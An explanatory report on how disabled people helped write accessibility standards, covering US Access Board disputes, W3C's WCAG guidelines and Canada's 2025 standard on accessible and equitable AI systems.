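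The Board had trouble deciding whether to require detectable warnings. Its 1991 guidelines required them over the whole curb ramp, not just a strip. In 1994, after a petition, the Board and two departments suspended the requirement to consider new research. In 1996 a committee reviewing the building guidelines recommended dropping the warnings at curb ramps but keeping them on station platforms. Less than five years later, when the suspension was close to expiring, the street committee recommended requiring them at curb ramps. No agency extended the suspension beyond 26 July 2001, so the old requirement came back into force, according to *406 Detectable Warnings*, Corada's reproduction of the Board's explanation.

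The two main American organisations of blind people disagreed. The National Federation of the Blind (not the British body of the same name) sat on the street committee and filed a minority report. It wanted warnings only on ramps sloped at 6.6 percent or less, and at medians and pedestrian islands, according to the Board's 2011 proposal, which Corada reproduces. A standard 1 in 12 ramp has a slope of about 8.3 percent, so it would have needed no domes under this plan.

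The Federation based its case on what a trained blind person can do. A comment in the National Federation of the Blind's *Comments to the Access Board on Detectable Warnings* argued that someone with a long cane or guide dog can usually find the edge of the street. It objected more strongly to the tones that help people locate the buttons at crossings, because four to eight of them sounding at one junction could distract someone listening to the traffic to decide when to cross.

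The American Council of the Blind, which had split from the Federation in 1961, backed the Board's draft in a comment by Melanie Brunson. Mitch Pomerantz, who sat on the Council's board of directors, rejected the idea that good training made the warnings and signals unnecessary in *Support for Proposed ADA Guidelines Re, Accessible Rights of Way*. The Council was also better represented on the committee, because one of its affiliates, the Council of Citizens with Low Vision International, had its own seat.

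Both sides mobilised. The National Federation of the Blind's *Saying No to Detectable Warnings Everywhere* describes a gathering in Oregon of about 75 people from 14 states, where a Federation representative set out its position. In *The Federation Is Attacked for Seeking to Enhance Mobility and Safety*, the Federation's president, Maurer (2003), complained of internet posts that called the Federation a terrorist organisation trying to kill blind people.

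The U.S. Access Board received more than 1,400 comments on its 2002 draft, 82 percent of them from disabled people and organisations representing them (*Board Receives Over 1400 Comments on Rights-of-Way Guidelines*, 2002). Among commenters who said they were blind or had low vision, those who wanted warnings on all curb ramps outnumbered opponents by two to one. This is weak evidence of what blind Americans in general wanted, because people chose whether to comment and both organisations were campaigning, but it does show that blind people disagreed among themselves.

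The Board sided with the majority and required the warnings wherever a pedestrian route meets a vehicle route. One argument for this decision is that an unnecessary strip of domes costs money and may jolt a wheelchair, but a blind person who misses the edge of the street may be killed. This argument is less convincing for the locator tones, because the Federation objected that the noise itself could be dangerous.

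A single seat for "blind people" would have hidden this dispute, because its holder could have presented only one organisation's view as the group's. Because several organisations sat on the committee, the Board received a specific alternative, including the slope at which a warning should become compulsory. The Board still had to choose between the two positions, and neither organisation had a veto.

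Bus ramps raised a different trade-off, between two needs of the same passengers. In 2010 the Board proposed new rules for buses, including a maximum ramp slope of 1 in 6. After comments closed, people pointed out that a new design achieved this gentler slope by putting part of the ramp inside the bus. That left wheelchair users less room at the top of the ramp and beside the fare machine, where they had to pay and turn towards a seat. It also added a change of slope partway up the ramp. The Board reopened comments in 2012 and held two more meetings before it issued the final rule in 2016.

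### The Board in late 2026

In January 2026, the U.S. Access Board reported 12 public members and one vacancy. With that seat empty, the public members no longer outnumber the 12 departments. Eight of the public members on the Board's membership list joined in 2022, so their four-year terms end in 2026 at the latest. The statute lets them stay until the president appoints successors, but they are easy to replace once their terms end.

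The chair is also vacant. In April the Board elected Tina Guenette, a public member and accessibility campaigner from Rhode Island, as vice-chair, to act as chair where required (U.S. Access Board, 2026). Because the vice-chair is a public member, the chair must be a federal official. The September notice for the 28 October meeting, in the U.S. Access Board's *Access Board News*, still listed Guenette as acting chair. The Board has gone without federal officers before, after changes of president, but this vacancy comes well into an administration's second year.

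Even a full Board would have limited control over its agenda. The White House's budget office reviews major rules before agencies publish them, and in January 2025 the Board's draft for self-service kiosks was withdrawn from that review. Blind customers often cannot use these kiosks because the touchscreens have no speech output. In September 2025 the Board put its rules for rail vehicles, passenger ships and electric-car chargers on inactive status, in line with the administration's deregulation policy. The rail requirements date from 1991, and in 2015 an advisory committee recommended updates to them. The Board's request for technical research money fell from $250,000 for 2025 to $20,000 for 2026.

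The only new design rule on the Board's programme for 2026 and 2027 was for adult changing tables in airports, and Congress had ordered that rule in a 2024 law.

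## How were web accessibility standards written with disabled users, and do they work?

The Access Board also writes the accessibility rules for the US government's websites and software. It takes most of its web requirements from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a private organisation that develops technical rules for the web. W3C published its first Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) in 1999 and version 2.0 in 2008. The guidelines tell developers how to build pages that disabled people can use, for instance by adding a text description to an image so that a blind person's screen reader can read it aloud. American and European law both rely on WCAG, so needs that W3C leaves out tend to be left out of the law too.

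### How W3C writes its guidelines

Companies, public bodies, universities and charities pay an annual fee to join W3C, and can then send staff to its working groups. Someone without a member organisation can take part as an "invited expert" if the group's chairs and W3C agree. Invited experts pay no fee, but W3C doesn't pay them, so a disabled person without an employer to fund their time usually works for nothing, while a company's accessibility specialist attends on a salary. The latest draft of version 3, W3C (2026), lists nine editors. Two are invited experts, and the others come from organisations such as Intel, the Library of Congress and Understood.org, a charity for people with learning differences. Disabled people do take part, but W3C reserves no seats for them, whereas US law reserves seats for them on the Access Board.

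Anyone may comment on a draft. W3C's *WCAG 2.0 Comments on Cognitive, Learning, and Language Disabilities* (2007) shows how the working group handled comments on its April 2006 draft. The group numbered each comment, recorded the change the sender wanted and drafted a reply, which members discussed before sending. Before a version becomes final, the group must also show that real websites can meet the requirements, and W3C's member organisations review the text.

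Some comments changed the guidelines substantially. WCAG 2.0 sorts its requirements into levels A, AA and AAA, and a site that claims AA must meet everything at A as well. The draft let a site claim AAA by meeting any half of the requirements at that level. Charles McCathieNevile, of the browser company Opera, objected that very many of the requirements for people with cognitive and reading disabilities were at AAA, so a site could earn the top status while doing little for them. The group agreed that a site must meet every AAA requirement to claim that level. It also moved clear link text from AA to A at the request of Chris Ridpath of the University of Toronto, who cited an investigation by Britain's Disability Rights Commission that had identified poor links as a key problem.

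The group turned down other requests because a requirement would not suit every site or because nobody could test it. For example, a Canadian government official wanted sites to warn first-time users about unusual features that might confuse them. The group replied that it would be hard to test whether an interface was unusual, and added a sentence of advice instead.

### What "testable" means

A requirement is testable if trained people who check the same page separately will nearly all reach the same answer. Software can check some requirements. At level AA, ordinary text needs a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background, which a program can calculate. A program can also find an image that has no text description, but a person has to judge whether a description conveys the same thing as the image. Version 1.0 told developers to "use the clearest and simplest language appropriate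 for a site's content", but two careful people could easily disagree about whether a page did so.

Gregg Vanderheiden, who co-chaired the working group, defended the testability rule in an email to its critics, *Letter of invitation re cognitive language and learning aspects of WCAG 2.0* (2006). He wrote that W3C expected WCAG to become a main international standard, so every site had to be able to meet it and someone had to be able to verify that it did. Developers had largely ignored the parts of version 1.0 that nobody could verify. The argument is reasonable, since a regulator can hardly penalise a company under a rule that two inspectors interpret differently.

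But many of the requirements that W3C did accept were not very testable either. *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (Power, Freire and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier experiment in which 22 experts and 27 non-experts checked pages against WCAG 2.0. For half of the requirements, the evaluators did not reach 80 percent agreement on whether a page had a problem. The experts missed 32 percent of the real problems, and 20 percent of the problems they reported were not real.

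### An American committee and a European standard

Congress added Section 508 to the US Rehabilitation Act in 1986, requiring federal agencies to buy technology that disabled people could use. It had no enforcement mechanism and few agencies complied, according to Route Fifty's *Section 508* (2007). Congress strengthened the law in 1998. In 2006 the Access Board appointed an advisory committee to help revise its outdated technical standards.

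The committee's report, TEITAC (2008), lists eleven technology companies as members, including Apple, IBM and Microsoft, along with four trade associations for such companies. Eight other members were disability organisations, among them the Hearing Loss Association of America, Paralyzed Veterans of America and the two organisations of blind people that had disagreed about detectable warnings. None of the eight was an organisation of people with intellectual or learning disabilities. The rest of the members included federal agencies, accessibility specialists and foreign governments.

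The Access Board pays its own public members, but it did not pay the committee's members. It could cover a member's travel only if the member showed that they couldn't afford it and the committee needed them there for balance. The subcommittees were open to anyone, and people who handed out papers had to bring copies in accessible formats such as braille.

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association on the committee, supported sending the report to the Board but listed its reservations in *Minority Report* (Salaets, 2008). Where the committee failed to agree, it printed the disputed text and the members' objections under their names. One disputed provision would have required products to have at least one mode that "accommodates cognitive, language, memory or learning impairments". IBM and Panasonic said nobody could measure this, and Microsoft added that the provision,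 as written, would cover a person in a coma.

The Board did not need the companies' consent. It issued the final rule in 2017, according to A11y Paradise's glossary entry *TEITAC*. The rule does require features that make products simpler for people with limited cognitive, language and learning abilities, but this requirement is brief and applies mainly to functions that the detailed technical requirements do not cover.

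The committee tried to match its wording on web pages to WCAG 2.0, and W3C accepted some of the committee's changes in return. The two groups shared several members, including a co-chair of the WCAG group. The committee pointed out that matching standards let disability campaigners concentrate on fewer drafting projects. But a group whose needs W3C rejects may face the same gap in several countries' rules.

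Europe's equivalent is EN 301 549, a standard for accessible digital products and services. The three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, write it through a joint working group managed by Spain's national standards body, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Revised TR 101551* (2026). The European Disability Forum, an umbrella group of disabled people's organisations, and ANEC, which represents consumers, have taken part in the work but, as elsewhere in European standardisation, have no vote. ETSI runs a public website to widen participation in revisions, but the joint working group makes the final decisions. Public agencies can also work through their national committees, as Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026) did on the latest revision.

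These representatives have less scope to change the requirements for web pages, because EN 301 549 takes those from WCAG. The version published on 2 September 2026 moves from WCAG 2.1 to WCAG 2.2, which W3C had finished in 2023. The new version will not carry a presumption of conformity until the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The accessibility company Deque expects that to happen on 22 January 2027 (*EN 301 549 v4.1.1 Is Final*).

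### The dispute over cognitive disability

Cognitive disabilities, such as intellectual disabilities, dyslexia and dementia, can affect reading, memory, attention or the ability to follow a series of steps. In 2002, Lisa Seeman, an invited expert at W3C who has a learning disability, asked W3C to do more for people with these disabilities. Her conference paper, *Inclusion Of Cognitive Disabilities in the Web Accessibility Movement*, proposed more practical techniques for web authors and a new definition of minimum accessibility.

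The April 2006 draft of WCAG 2.0, however, weakened the requirement for plain language. It had been a top-priority requirement in version 1.0, but its nearest equivalent was now at AAA, the highest level, and asked only for supplementary content when a text demanded more than a lower secondary education. Juicy Studio, a web development site, pointed out that a page had to identify its language, such as English or French, at the lowest level, but how clearly it used that language mattered only at the highest. W3C still listed learning difficulties and cognitive limitations among the disabilities that the guidelines addressed.

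A formal objection sent to W3C on 20 June 2006 asked it to take both groups off the list and to promise further requirements for them later (Seeman, 2006). The objectors argued that other organisations had published better guidelines, and that developers who believed WCAG covered cognitive disability would not look for them.

Almost 60 people and organisations signed, including Mencap, a British learning disability charity, and Inclusion Europe, which represents people with intellectual disabilities and their families. Seeman explained in a second email that only members of the working group could formally object, so W3C would treat the other signatures as a comment.

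Seeman, who wrote W3C specifications, also commented from experience that WCAG was the only W3C specification too hard to follow, because the reader had to remember what each numbered item stood for. Seeman often left cheques undeposited because online forms with short, unclear labels were so difficult. Seeman suggested that W3C test websites with people who have different learning disabilities, find out what helps and add it to the guidelines.

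Gian Sampson-Wild, who also signed the objection, blamed the testability rule. Requirements for people with cognitive disabilities tend to concern a page's writing, while those for other groups more often concern its code, which is easier to check. So although the rule applied equally to every disability, it excluded more of what people with cognitive disabilities needed.

The Danish Council of Organisations of Disabled People pointed out that public websites would not have to meet the reading requirement if it stayed at level AAA, because the EU and many national governments adopted WCAG at level AA.

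Vanderheiden replied to the objectors in November that the working group would not remove its claim, because the draft did help people with cognitive disabilities in some ways. For instance, it required consistent page design and relief from time limits, and its coding requirements let specialised software adapt a page. He said the group had rejected good proposals for every kind of disability because it could not find a reliable way to check them. He invited the objectors and other specialists to two telephone meetings.

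*Recollection of phone calls on learning disabilities and WCAG 2*, an anonymous participant's account published by Clark, is hostile to the working group. According to this account, the organisers tried on the first call to persuade people that nobody could define cognitive disability and that too little research existed on how to help. On the second call, Vanderheiden read out a proposed warning about the limits of WCAG, and quite a few people complained that they could not understand it. This is one critic's memory, but the working group's draft replies of March 2007 include such a warning and a call for more research.

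In those replies, the group agreed that clear writing was "highly desirable" but said it could not find a way to test for it. It moved the old plain-language wording into optional advice and proposed two new requirements, one of which was to divide pages into titled sections. The objectors won few of the requirements they wanted, but they did win a more honest description of the guidelines. The version published in 2008 kept cognitive limitations on its list and warned that even AAA pages would not be accessible to everyone, particularly people with cognitive, language and learning disabilities.

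Vanderheiden was probably right that developers would have ignored a vague rule about plain language. But the later experiment with evaluators suggests that the group overestimated how testable its other requirements were. The group could not have known that in 2006, but if it had dropped every requirement that evaluators couldn't check reliably, WCAG 2.0 would have been much shorter.

W3C later created a task force on cognitive and learning disabilities. *Cognitive Accessibility Roadmap and Gap Analysis* (Seeman and Cooper, 2018) set out the needs that web technology still did not meet. W3C also published separate advice, *Making content usable for people with cognitive and learning disabilities*, which a site can ignore and still conform to WCAG. Seeman (2016) was still reminding the working group of the objection.

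WCAG 2.2 finally required that sites not make people rely on memory alone to log in, or make them retype information they have already given in the same process. The second requirement addresses part of the problem with forms that Seeman had described 17 years earlier.

### Cognitive disability in the 2026 drafts

W3C wants WCAG 3 to cover more of the needs of people with cognitive disabilities, according to its *WCAG 3 Introduction*. The drafts divide requirements into "core" and "supplemental". In the March 2026 draft, a site had to meet every core requirement and some supplemental ones to reach Bronze, the lowest level. Paradigma Digital, a software company, explains that the required share of supplemental requirements applied separately to each "Functional Performance Statement", which describes one kind of user need. A site therefore could not make up for neglecting one kind of need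 by doing more for another.

W3C dropped this arrangement in September. A site now conforms by meeting the core requirements alone, and supplemental ones count only towards higher reporting tiers. The previous December, Vanderheiden (2025) had warned about optional requirements in *Thoughts on Conformance Section of Draft WCAG 3*, arguing that a requirement is not essential if a site need not meet it. People with cognitive disabilities will therefore gain from version 3 mainly if W3C classes their needs as core. W3C has not made its final choices, and AbilityNet (2026), in *WCAG 3.0 overview and update 2026*, does not expect a finished version before 2028.

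The September draft also may offer a way around the testability problem. An organisation can make an "assertion", a public statement that it has done something, such as testing its captions with people who need them and fixing the problems they found. Inspectors would only have to agree on whether the tests and repairs took place, not on whether the captions were good. A similar assertion could cover plain language. But assertions currently count only above the conformance level, so a law that requires conformance would not require any testing with users.

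### Problems the guidelines miss

A disabled person may be unable to use a website because the standard doesn't cover the problem, because the developer did not follow the standard, or because nobody made the developer follow it. Disabled people who help write a standard can directly fix only the first of these.

The best evidence on how much WCAG misses comes from the study by Power and colleagues, in which 32 blind people used 16 websites, including those of the British Museum, Royal Mail and Ticketmaster. Ten people tried each site. They said aloud what they were doing as they carried out tasks such as booking concert tickets or looking up council tax, and rated the severity of each problem they met. The researchers recorded 1,383 problems and checked whether a WCAG requirement was directly relevant to each.

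WCAG 2.0 covered 50.4 percent of the problems, compared with 43.3 percent for version 1.0, a difference too small for the researchers to rule out chance. Many of the problems that version 2.0 missed concerned how a site organised its information. In 187 cases, people could not find something where they expected it, or found it somewhere they did not expect. Sighted people have these problems too, so they could be called ordinary usability problems, but Power and colleagues cited earlier research in which blind people rated such shared problems as more severe than sighted people did.

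In 8.4 percent of all cases, the site followed the relevant requirement and the person still had the problem. Unclear links caused 117 problems, and 41 of those occurred on pages that met the requirement for clear link text, which W3C had moved to level A after Ridpath's comment. Research with disabled users had helped raise the requirement's priority, but the recommended solution often failed. In another 16 cases, a site provided a written description of a video, as WCAG allowed, but blind users wanted a spoken one.

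Power and colleagues also found no significant difference between sites that conformed to WCAG 2.0 and sites that did not. This is weak evidence against WCAG, because a wide search turned up only one site at AA and one at AAA. The researchers counted seven sites as conforming, including three that had narrowly failed a single requirement. By their figures, those seven sites averaged about 59 problems each and the other nine averaged 108. The study had too few sites, and tasks that differed too much, to show whether conformance caused the gap, but it does not show that conformance is useless.

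These results apply to WCAG 2.0 and to blind people who were mostly experienced computer users. They don't show what share of problems WCAG covers for people with cognitive disabilities. The 2006 objectors would presumably have expected that share to be lower than for blind users.

### Requirements that developers ignore

In the other 42 percent of cases, WCAG had a relevant requirement but the site did not meet it. For blind users of these sites, developers' failure to follow the guidelines mattered almost as much as gaps in the guidelines.

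WebAIM, an American accessibility organisation, scans the home pages of the top million websites every year with an automated tool. In 2026 it found an average of 56.1 errors per page, up from 51 the year before, according to WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026). The share of pages with at least one detected failure rose from 94.8 to 95.9 percent. That is still slightly below the 97.8 percent WebAIM found in 2019, according to yearly figures collected by Ott, a web designer.

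A better-written standard would do little to prevent most of these errors. Since the survey began, almost all of them have been of the same six kinds, including low-contrast text and images with no text description. WCAG has clear requirements for both, and free software can find the failures. The rise also came after 28 June 2025, when the European Accessibility Act began requiring many private companies to make their digital services accessible. But the survey covers sites worldwide, so it cannot show whether the law failed in Europe.

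WebAIM's figures are a rough guide to what disabled people experience. An automated tool misses problems that need human judgement, such as a misleading image description, so a page with no detected errors may still be unusable. A count of 56 errors also doesn't show how many people were unable to use the page. The figures cover home pages, which may differ from the pages where people pay a bill or fill in a form.

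### Laws that nobody enforces

Many of the million sites may have no legal duty to follow WCAG, but US federal agencies do. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, reports every year on how well agencies comply with Section 508. In GSA's *FY 2025 Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment*, released in March 2026, the average conformance score was 1.96 on a five-point scale. Fewer than half of the agencies' most-used websites, documents and other digital products fully conformed, according to GSA's *Executive Summary*. FedScoop's *Government not meeting minimum accessibility standards on federal websites, GSA report finds* reported that an earlier assessment put the figure for top-viewed online content below 30 percent. GSA has since changed its criteria, so the two figures do not show whether agencies improved.

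The agencies reported these figures themselves. GSA analysed 212 submissions, 152 of them from components of larger agencies. Agencies that test little may not know how badly they are doing, so the real situation could be worse than reported. GSA cautioned that the results were not a definitive scorecard, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

About half the agencies did not routinely test their technology for accessibility, and nearly half did not check whether products they bought met the standard. Most did not test products with disabled people before releasing them, according to FedScoop's *Government tech largely falls short on accessibility requirements, GSA finds*. GSA asked Congress to strengthen enforcement and oversight. Section 508 had lacked these in 1986, and the enforcement deadline and detailed standards added later have evidently not been enough. Having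 more disabled people on the committee that revised the standards would not have made agencies check what they bought.

### Why no study isolates the effect of participation

None of this evidence shows how much difference disabled people made by helping to write the guidelines. A fair test would compare WCAG with guidelines that people without disabilities had written alone for the same websites. No such guidelines exist, because disabled people and their organisations contributed to WCAG 2.0 and to the standards based on it.

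Comparing versions of WCAG does not isolate the effect of who wrote them, because between versions 1.0 and 2.0 W3C changed the structure, the testability rule and the technical advice as well as the people in the working group. Even if version 2.0 had covered far more of blind users' problems, nobody could have said which change was responsible. Comparing countries is no easier, since many adopt the same W3C text and differ mainly in how they enforce it.

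The usual measures also reflect other people's decisions. If disabled members persuaded a committee to add a good requirement and developers ignored it, WebAIM's error count would rise, as long as its tool could detect the failures. The members' success would then look like a setback. If the committee rejected the requirement, the count would stay the same, but disabled people would be no better off.

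The records of comments show individual effects. Ridpath used evidence from disabled people to raise the level of a requirement, and the 2006 objection made W3C admit a limit. But the records do not show what the working group would have done without these interventions, or how often disabled members changed a draft before publication.

Researchers could better test whether disabled members improve a standard by running an experiment. Two groups, one with disabled members and one without, would write requirements for the same task, such as filling in a benefits form. Developers would build a page to each set of requirements, and disabled people who had joined neither group would try both pages. Every developer would have to follow the requirements, so differences in enforcement would not affect the results. The experiment would need many groups, because any two might differ for other reasons,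 such as one having an unusually good writer.

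## What changed when disabled people helped to write an AI standard?

On 3 December 2025 Accessibility Standards Canada, a government body, published *CAN-ASC-6.2:2025* (2025), a national AI standard that disabled people had helped to write. Part of it covers whether disabled people can use an AI system, much as WCAG does for websites. The newer part covers how AI systems treat disabled people when organisations use those systems to rank job applicants, assess claims or look for fraud. For example, a blind applicant may fill in an accessible form and still lose the job because the employer's software learned from the careers of sighted people.

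### Who sat on the committee

The Canadian parliament set up Accessibility Standards Canada in 2019, and disabled people make up a majority of its board. At least 30 percent of the experts on each of its technical committees must be disabled people, and another 30 percent must come from other groups, such as women and Indigenous people. US law guarantees disabled people about the same minimum share of seats on the Access Board.

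Accessibility Standards Canada's committee members are volunteers, but it pays disabled members who aren't paid by another organisation, according to its *Technical committees*. It also provides accommodations. A disabled person without an employer can therefore afford to take part, which is often not true at W3C.

The AI committee had 17 members, so at least six had to be disabled. The published list does not show how many were. Accessibility Standards Canada's announcement, *Canada releases world's first standard on accessible and equitable AI*, describes the committee as "primarily" disabled people and members of "equity-deserving groups", but those groups include women, so the phrase reveals little about how many members were disabled. The number may well have been higher than six, since Accessibility Standards Canada reported that disabled people made up half of the members across all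 its committees in 2022.

Canadian rules also require a balance of interests, so no single category can dominate the voting. The list has three members for consumers and the public interest, six for universities and research bodies, three for government and five for business. But some of the labels are odd. The three "government" members are a college professor and staff from two disability federations. An adviser from Statistics Canada, the national statistics office, is under "business", and an adviser from the telecommunications regulator is under "consumer and public interest". Anyone checking the committee's balance would have to look at where members worked instead of their categories.

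On that basis, disabled people's organisations had a modest presence. Neither of the two federations, the European Disability Forum and the Swedish Disability Rights Federation, was Canadian. Gary Birch ran the Neil Squire Society, a Canadian charity that provides technology and employment services to disabled people. No member came from a trade union, although some of the standard's rules cover the surveillance of employees. No member came from an organisation specifically of people with intellectual disabilities.

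### Who wrote the first draft

The Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto prepared the committee's draft, and its director, Jutta Treviranus, chaired the committee, according to the centre's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems Standard*. Much of the content had already appeared in August 2024 in Accessibility Standards Canada's guide, *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems*. This included the idea of statistical discrimination, which Treviranus had developed in earlier research. The 30 percent rule therefore does not fully explain the standard's most distinctive idea, which came from a research centre that had worked with disabled people for years.

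*Protecting People with Disabilities* (Neogi, 2024), a master's project at the same university, found that the draft was also hard to follow, and that readers needed technical and legal expertise to use it. Neogi worked with a support group to prepare plain explanations for committee members who lacked that background. UPIAS had argued in the 1970s that disabled people have to become their own experts, and the explanations were an attempt to help them do so.

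Members of other Canadian committees had less help and struggled. The Inclusive Design Research Centre's *A Review of the Standards Development Process* (2024), funded by Accessibility Standards Canada, reports that some members had paid for their own accommodations. Others had expected to edit an existing document and were surprised to have to write a whole standard. The centre also taught 16 disabled people how standards work, partly through a board game, and asked them to criticise the process. They thought the public was invited too late, at the comment stage, and wanted a say when a committee's terms of reference were written. There were plenty of willing people, with 150 applying for the 16 places within a week.

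### How a system can be 99 percent accurate and still fail disabled people

Accessibility Standards Canada defines statistical discrimination as the harm that statistical reasoning does to people who are far from the average in the data. (Economists use the term to mean judging individuals by the average of their group.) Under this definition, the harm differs from ordinary bias in the data because it remains even when the data includes disabled people in proportion to their numbers.

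Suppose an employer uses software to predict which of 1,000 applicants would do a job well, based on how long each takes to finish an online test. Of the 990 typical applicants, 790 finish quickly and would do the job well, while 200 finish slowly and would do it badly. The other ten are atypical. One uses a screen reader, another types with a switch, and a third tires easily after a long illness. All ten finish slowly but would do the job well.

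If the software rejects everyone who is slow, it is right about all 990 typical applicants and wrong about all ten atypical ones, which makes it 99 percent accurate. If it accepts slow applicants too, it is right about the ten but wrong about 200 others, and its accuracy falls to 80 percent. Developers usually train such software to make as few mistakes as possible, so it will learn to reject slow applicants. An employer who looks only at overall accuracy will not see that the software is wrong about every atypical applicant.

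More data of the same kind does not help. The ten atypical applicants are 1 percent of all applicants and already 1 percent of the data. With 100,000 applicants in the same proportions, the first rule makes 1,000 mistakes and the second makes 20,000, so the software still uses the first rule, which rejects everyone who is slow and is 99 percent accurate.

Developers could instead count each mistake about an atypical applicant more than 20 times as heavily as other mistakes. That would move the software towards the second rule, but the employer would then have to screen out 200 unsuitable people another way. A better solution would be to record why atypical applicants were slow and ignore their test times. This works only if applicants are willing to disclose a disability and the data contain enough people like them. As Neogi points out, disabled people do not form a distinct cluster, so an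 adjustment that is right for the screen-reader user does nothing for the person recovering from an illness.

The definition is therefore sound but narrower than it may appear. Proportional data does not solve the problem, but extra data about unusual cases or better information about each person sometimes can. The 2024 guide also claimed that the more accurate a system is, the less it generalises. This can happen when developers fit a system too closely to its training records, but it is not true in general, because generalising well means being accurate about new people. The mistake does not affect the guide's practical advice to measure accuracy separately for disabled people and not to dismiss their complaints as rare exceptions.

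Fraud and security checks are a harder case, because they are designed to find unusual behaviour. Someone whose assistant logs in and pays bills for them may look like the victim of a stolen password. The guide warns that such systems flag disabled people disproportionately, and recommends that a person oversee any decision to investigate.

### What organisations have to do

In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The difference matters most in the rules on governance. Every process for planning, buying, building or monitoring an AI system shall include disabled people "in governance and decision-making", but the clause that explains how only requires an organisation to ask for their input and encourage their involvement. The standard recommends, but does not require, giving disabled people jobs or places on boards and steering committees. On Arnstein's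 ladder, the detailed requirement is consultation and the recommendation is nearer to partnership.

The standard requires an organisation to include disabled people whom a system may affect as active participants in decisions about its risks. The organisation must also work with national disability organisations to set its limits for unacceptable harm. Before it deploys a system that affects disabled people, it must pay disabled people or their organisations to test whether the system is accessible.

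An organisation that intends to use an AI system must announce this in its accessibility plan and notify national disability organisations. The duty covers every AI system, even one with no obvious effect on disabled people. Such a broad rule makes sense because a company may not realise that a scheduling tool penalises employees with regular hospital appointments. But the notices could overwhelm the people who receive them. The Canadian Association of the Deaf puts the number of federally regulated bodies at more than 7,000. If each sent one notice a year, a disability organisation would receive about 28 every working day.

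The standard requires organisations to report a system's results separately for disabled people. The face-matching software at the imaginary benefits office wrongly refused 300 of 10,000 genuine claimants, including 60 of the 200 whose faces it read badly. Suppose those 200 are among 2,000 disabled claimants, and the software treats the other 1,800 like everyone else. It then refuses about 5.2 percent of disabled claimants and 2.4 percent of others. With separate results, the office would notice a problem that it could not see in the overall rate of 3 percent. But 5.2 percent is still far below the 30 percent refusal rate for people with burns or facial paralysis, and the standard does not require the office to report on them as a separate group.

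An annex does discuss a similar case, in which face-recognition data was collected from 100,000 people, more than 90 percent of them without disabilities. An airline could use the data to help staff check passports, provided a person can identify a passenger on the spot without delay. Using it to control the entrance to a building, with no human oversight and no other way in, would be inappropriate.

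The standard also addresses cumulative harm, the combined effect of many small harms. Most rules on AI concentrate on decisions with serious consequences, such as refusing a loan. But a person might also face 20 minor automated decisions a year, about things like which messages a helpdesk answers first. If each system is wrong about a typical person 1 percent of the time, that person has an 18 percent chance of at least one mistake. If each is wrong about an atypical person 10 percent of the time, the chance is 88 percent (assuming the mistakes are independent). Each organisation could truthfully describe its own system as low-risk. The standard tells organisations to take the combined effect into account and, where serious harm is possible, not to delay protective measures just because nobody can quantify the risk.

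However, no single organisation can see all 20 decisions. The proposed remedy requires each organisation to publish a registry of the harms, contested decisions and access barriers that people report, including those from minor decisions. If someone creates a shared national system, organisations must submit their records to it. Until then, anyone tracing cumulative harm will have to combine records from separate registries.

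The strongest protection is consent. An organisation may use AI to help make decisions about disabled people only if they understand and agree, and have an equivalent alternative. They can ask for a decision made without AI, or for one in which a person supervises the AI and confirms the result. The alternative must match the automated route in availability, timeliness, cost and convenience. A human review that takes six weeks when the software takes two days would not qualify, because few applicants could wait that long.

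This protects the ten atypical applicants without requiring anyone to repair the software. But it is expensive, because the employer must keep people with the right expertise to do work that it may have bought the software to avoid. A human reviewer may also be prejudiced. And if only disabled applicants asked for a human reviewer, asking would reveal a disability. The standard reduces this risk by offering the choice to everyone affected by a decision, including clients and employees.

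### What the public comments changed

The public could comment on the draft for 60 days, until 5 May 2025. In its *Feedback form for public review* (2025), Accessibility Standards Canada asked people to give the section number, what to change, what to change it to and why. People could attach a video, which let deaf people comment in sign language, but the format still suited people who could already read a standard clause by clause.

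The Canadian Association of the Deaf, a national organisation of deaf people, helped to write an AI standard through its *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). The association's requests can be compared with the standard's final text.

| What the association asked for | What the final standard contains |
|---|---|
| A right to refuse or adapt AI that an organisation offers as an accommodation | A right to alternatives, with notes explaining that deaf people must be able to choose a human interpreter |
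| Pay for disabled people at every stage, not only testing | Paid involvement in design and development, and in impact assessments before a purchased system goes into use |
| Separate results for each type of disability | Separate results for disabled people, with no required breakdown by type |
| A registry run by disabled people | A registry run by each organisation |
| A duty to hire disabled people | A recommendation to recruit them |
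| A principle that disabled people "gain their full rights" | A principle that they do not lose rights |

The passages on sign language look like a response to the association, though others may have asked for the same thing. One warns that AI interpreting can harm deaf people in courts and hospitals, and says that they should be able to switch to a human interpreter at any time. The passages are in notes, which under the standard's rules explain requirements but do not create them. The actual requirement is the more general one to provide an equivalent alternative.

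The association argued that a rule against losing rights protects people least where they have the fewest rights. For example, a deaf person whose building has no visual fire alarm loses nothing if an AI system leaves things as they are. The committee kept its wording.

The request for separate results by type of disability is persuasive, as the benefits office example shows, but it conflicts with privacy. If an employer has three deaf-blind applicants and reports that its software rejected all of them, colleagues may be able to work out who they are. The standard notes that disability data is unusually easy to trace to a person, and it requires organisations to make re-identification impossible. They probably can't do that for very small groups. A committee could have required a breakdown for groups that were large enough, and had an independent auditor examine the results for smaller groups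 in confidence.

The association also objected to the technical rules for accessibility, which come from the European standard EN 301 549 and, for web pages, ultimately from WCAG. WCAG requires sign language only at level AAA, and only for some recorded media, so a website can meet the level that governments usually adopt without offering any. Although disabled people had helped to write the new Canadian standard, it has the same gap. They had more success with plain language. Explanations of how an AI system works and makes decisions must meet a separate Canadian plain-language standard, a kind of requirement that W3C had refused to put in WCAG 2.0.

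At least one requirement became weaker. According to *Accessibility And Artificial Intelligence In The Workplace*, a law firm's summary (Samuels, 2025), the draft required organisations to acknowledge and respond to complaints within 24 hours. The final text says "in a timely manner". A day is very little time to answer a serious complaint, but the committee could have kept the deadline for the acknowledgement alone. The change removed one of the few numbers that an inspector could have checked. The wording on surveillance was also weaker than in the 2024 guide, which advised organisations not to use AI for surveillance at all, while the standard rules out only its "discriminatory use".

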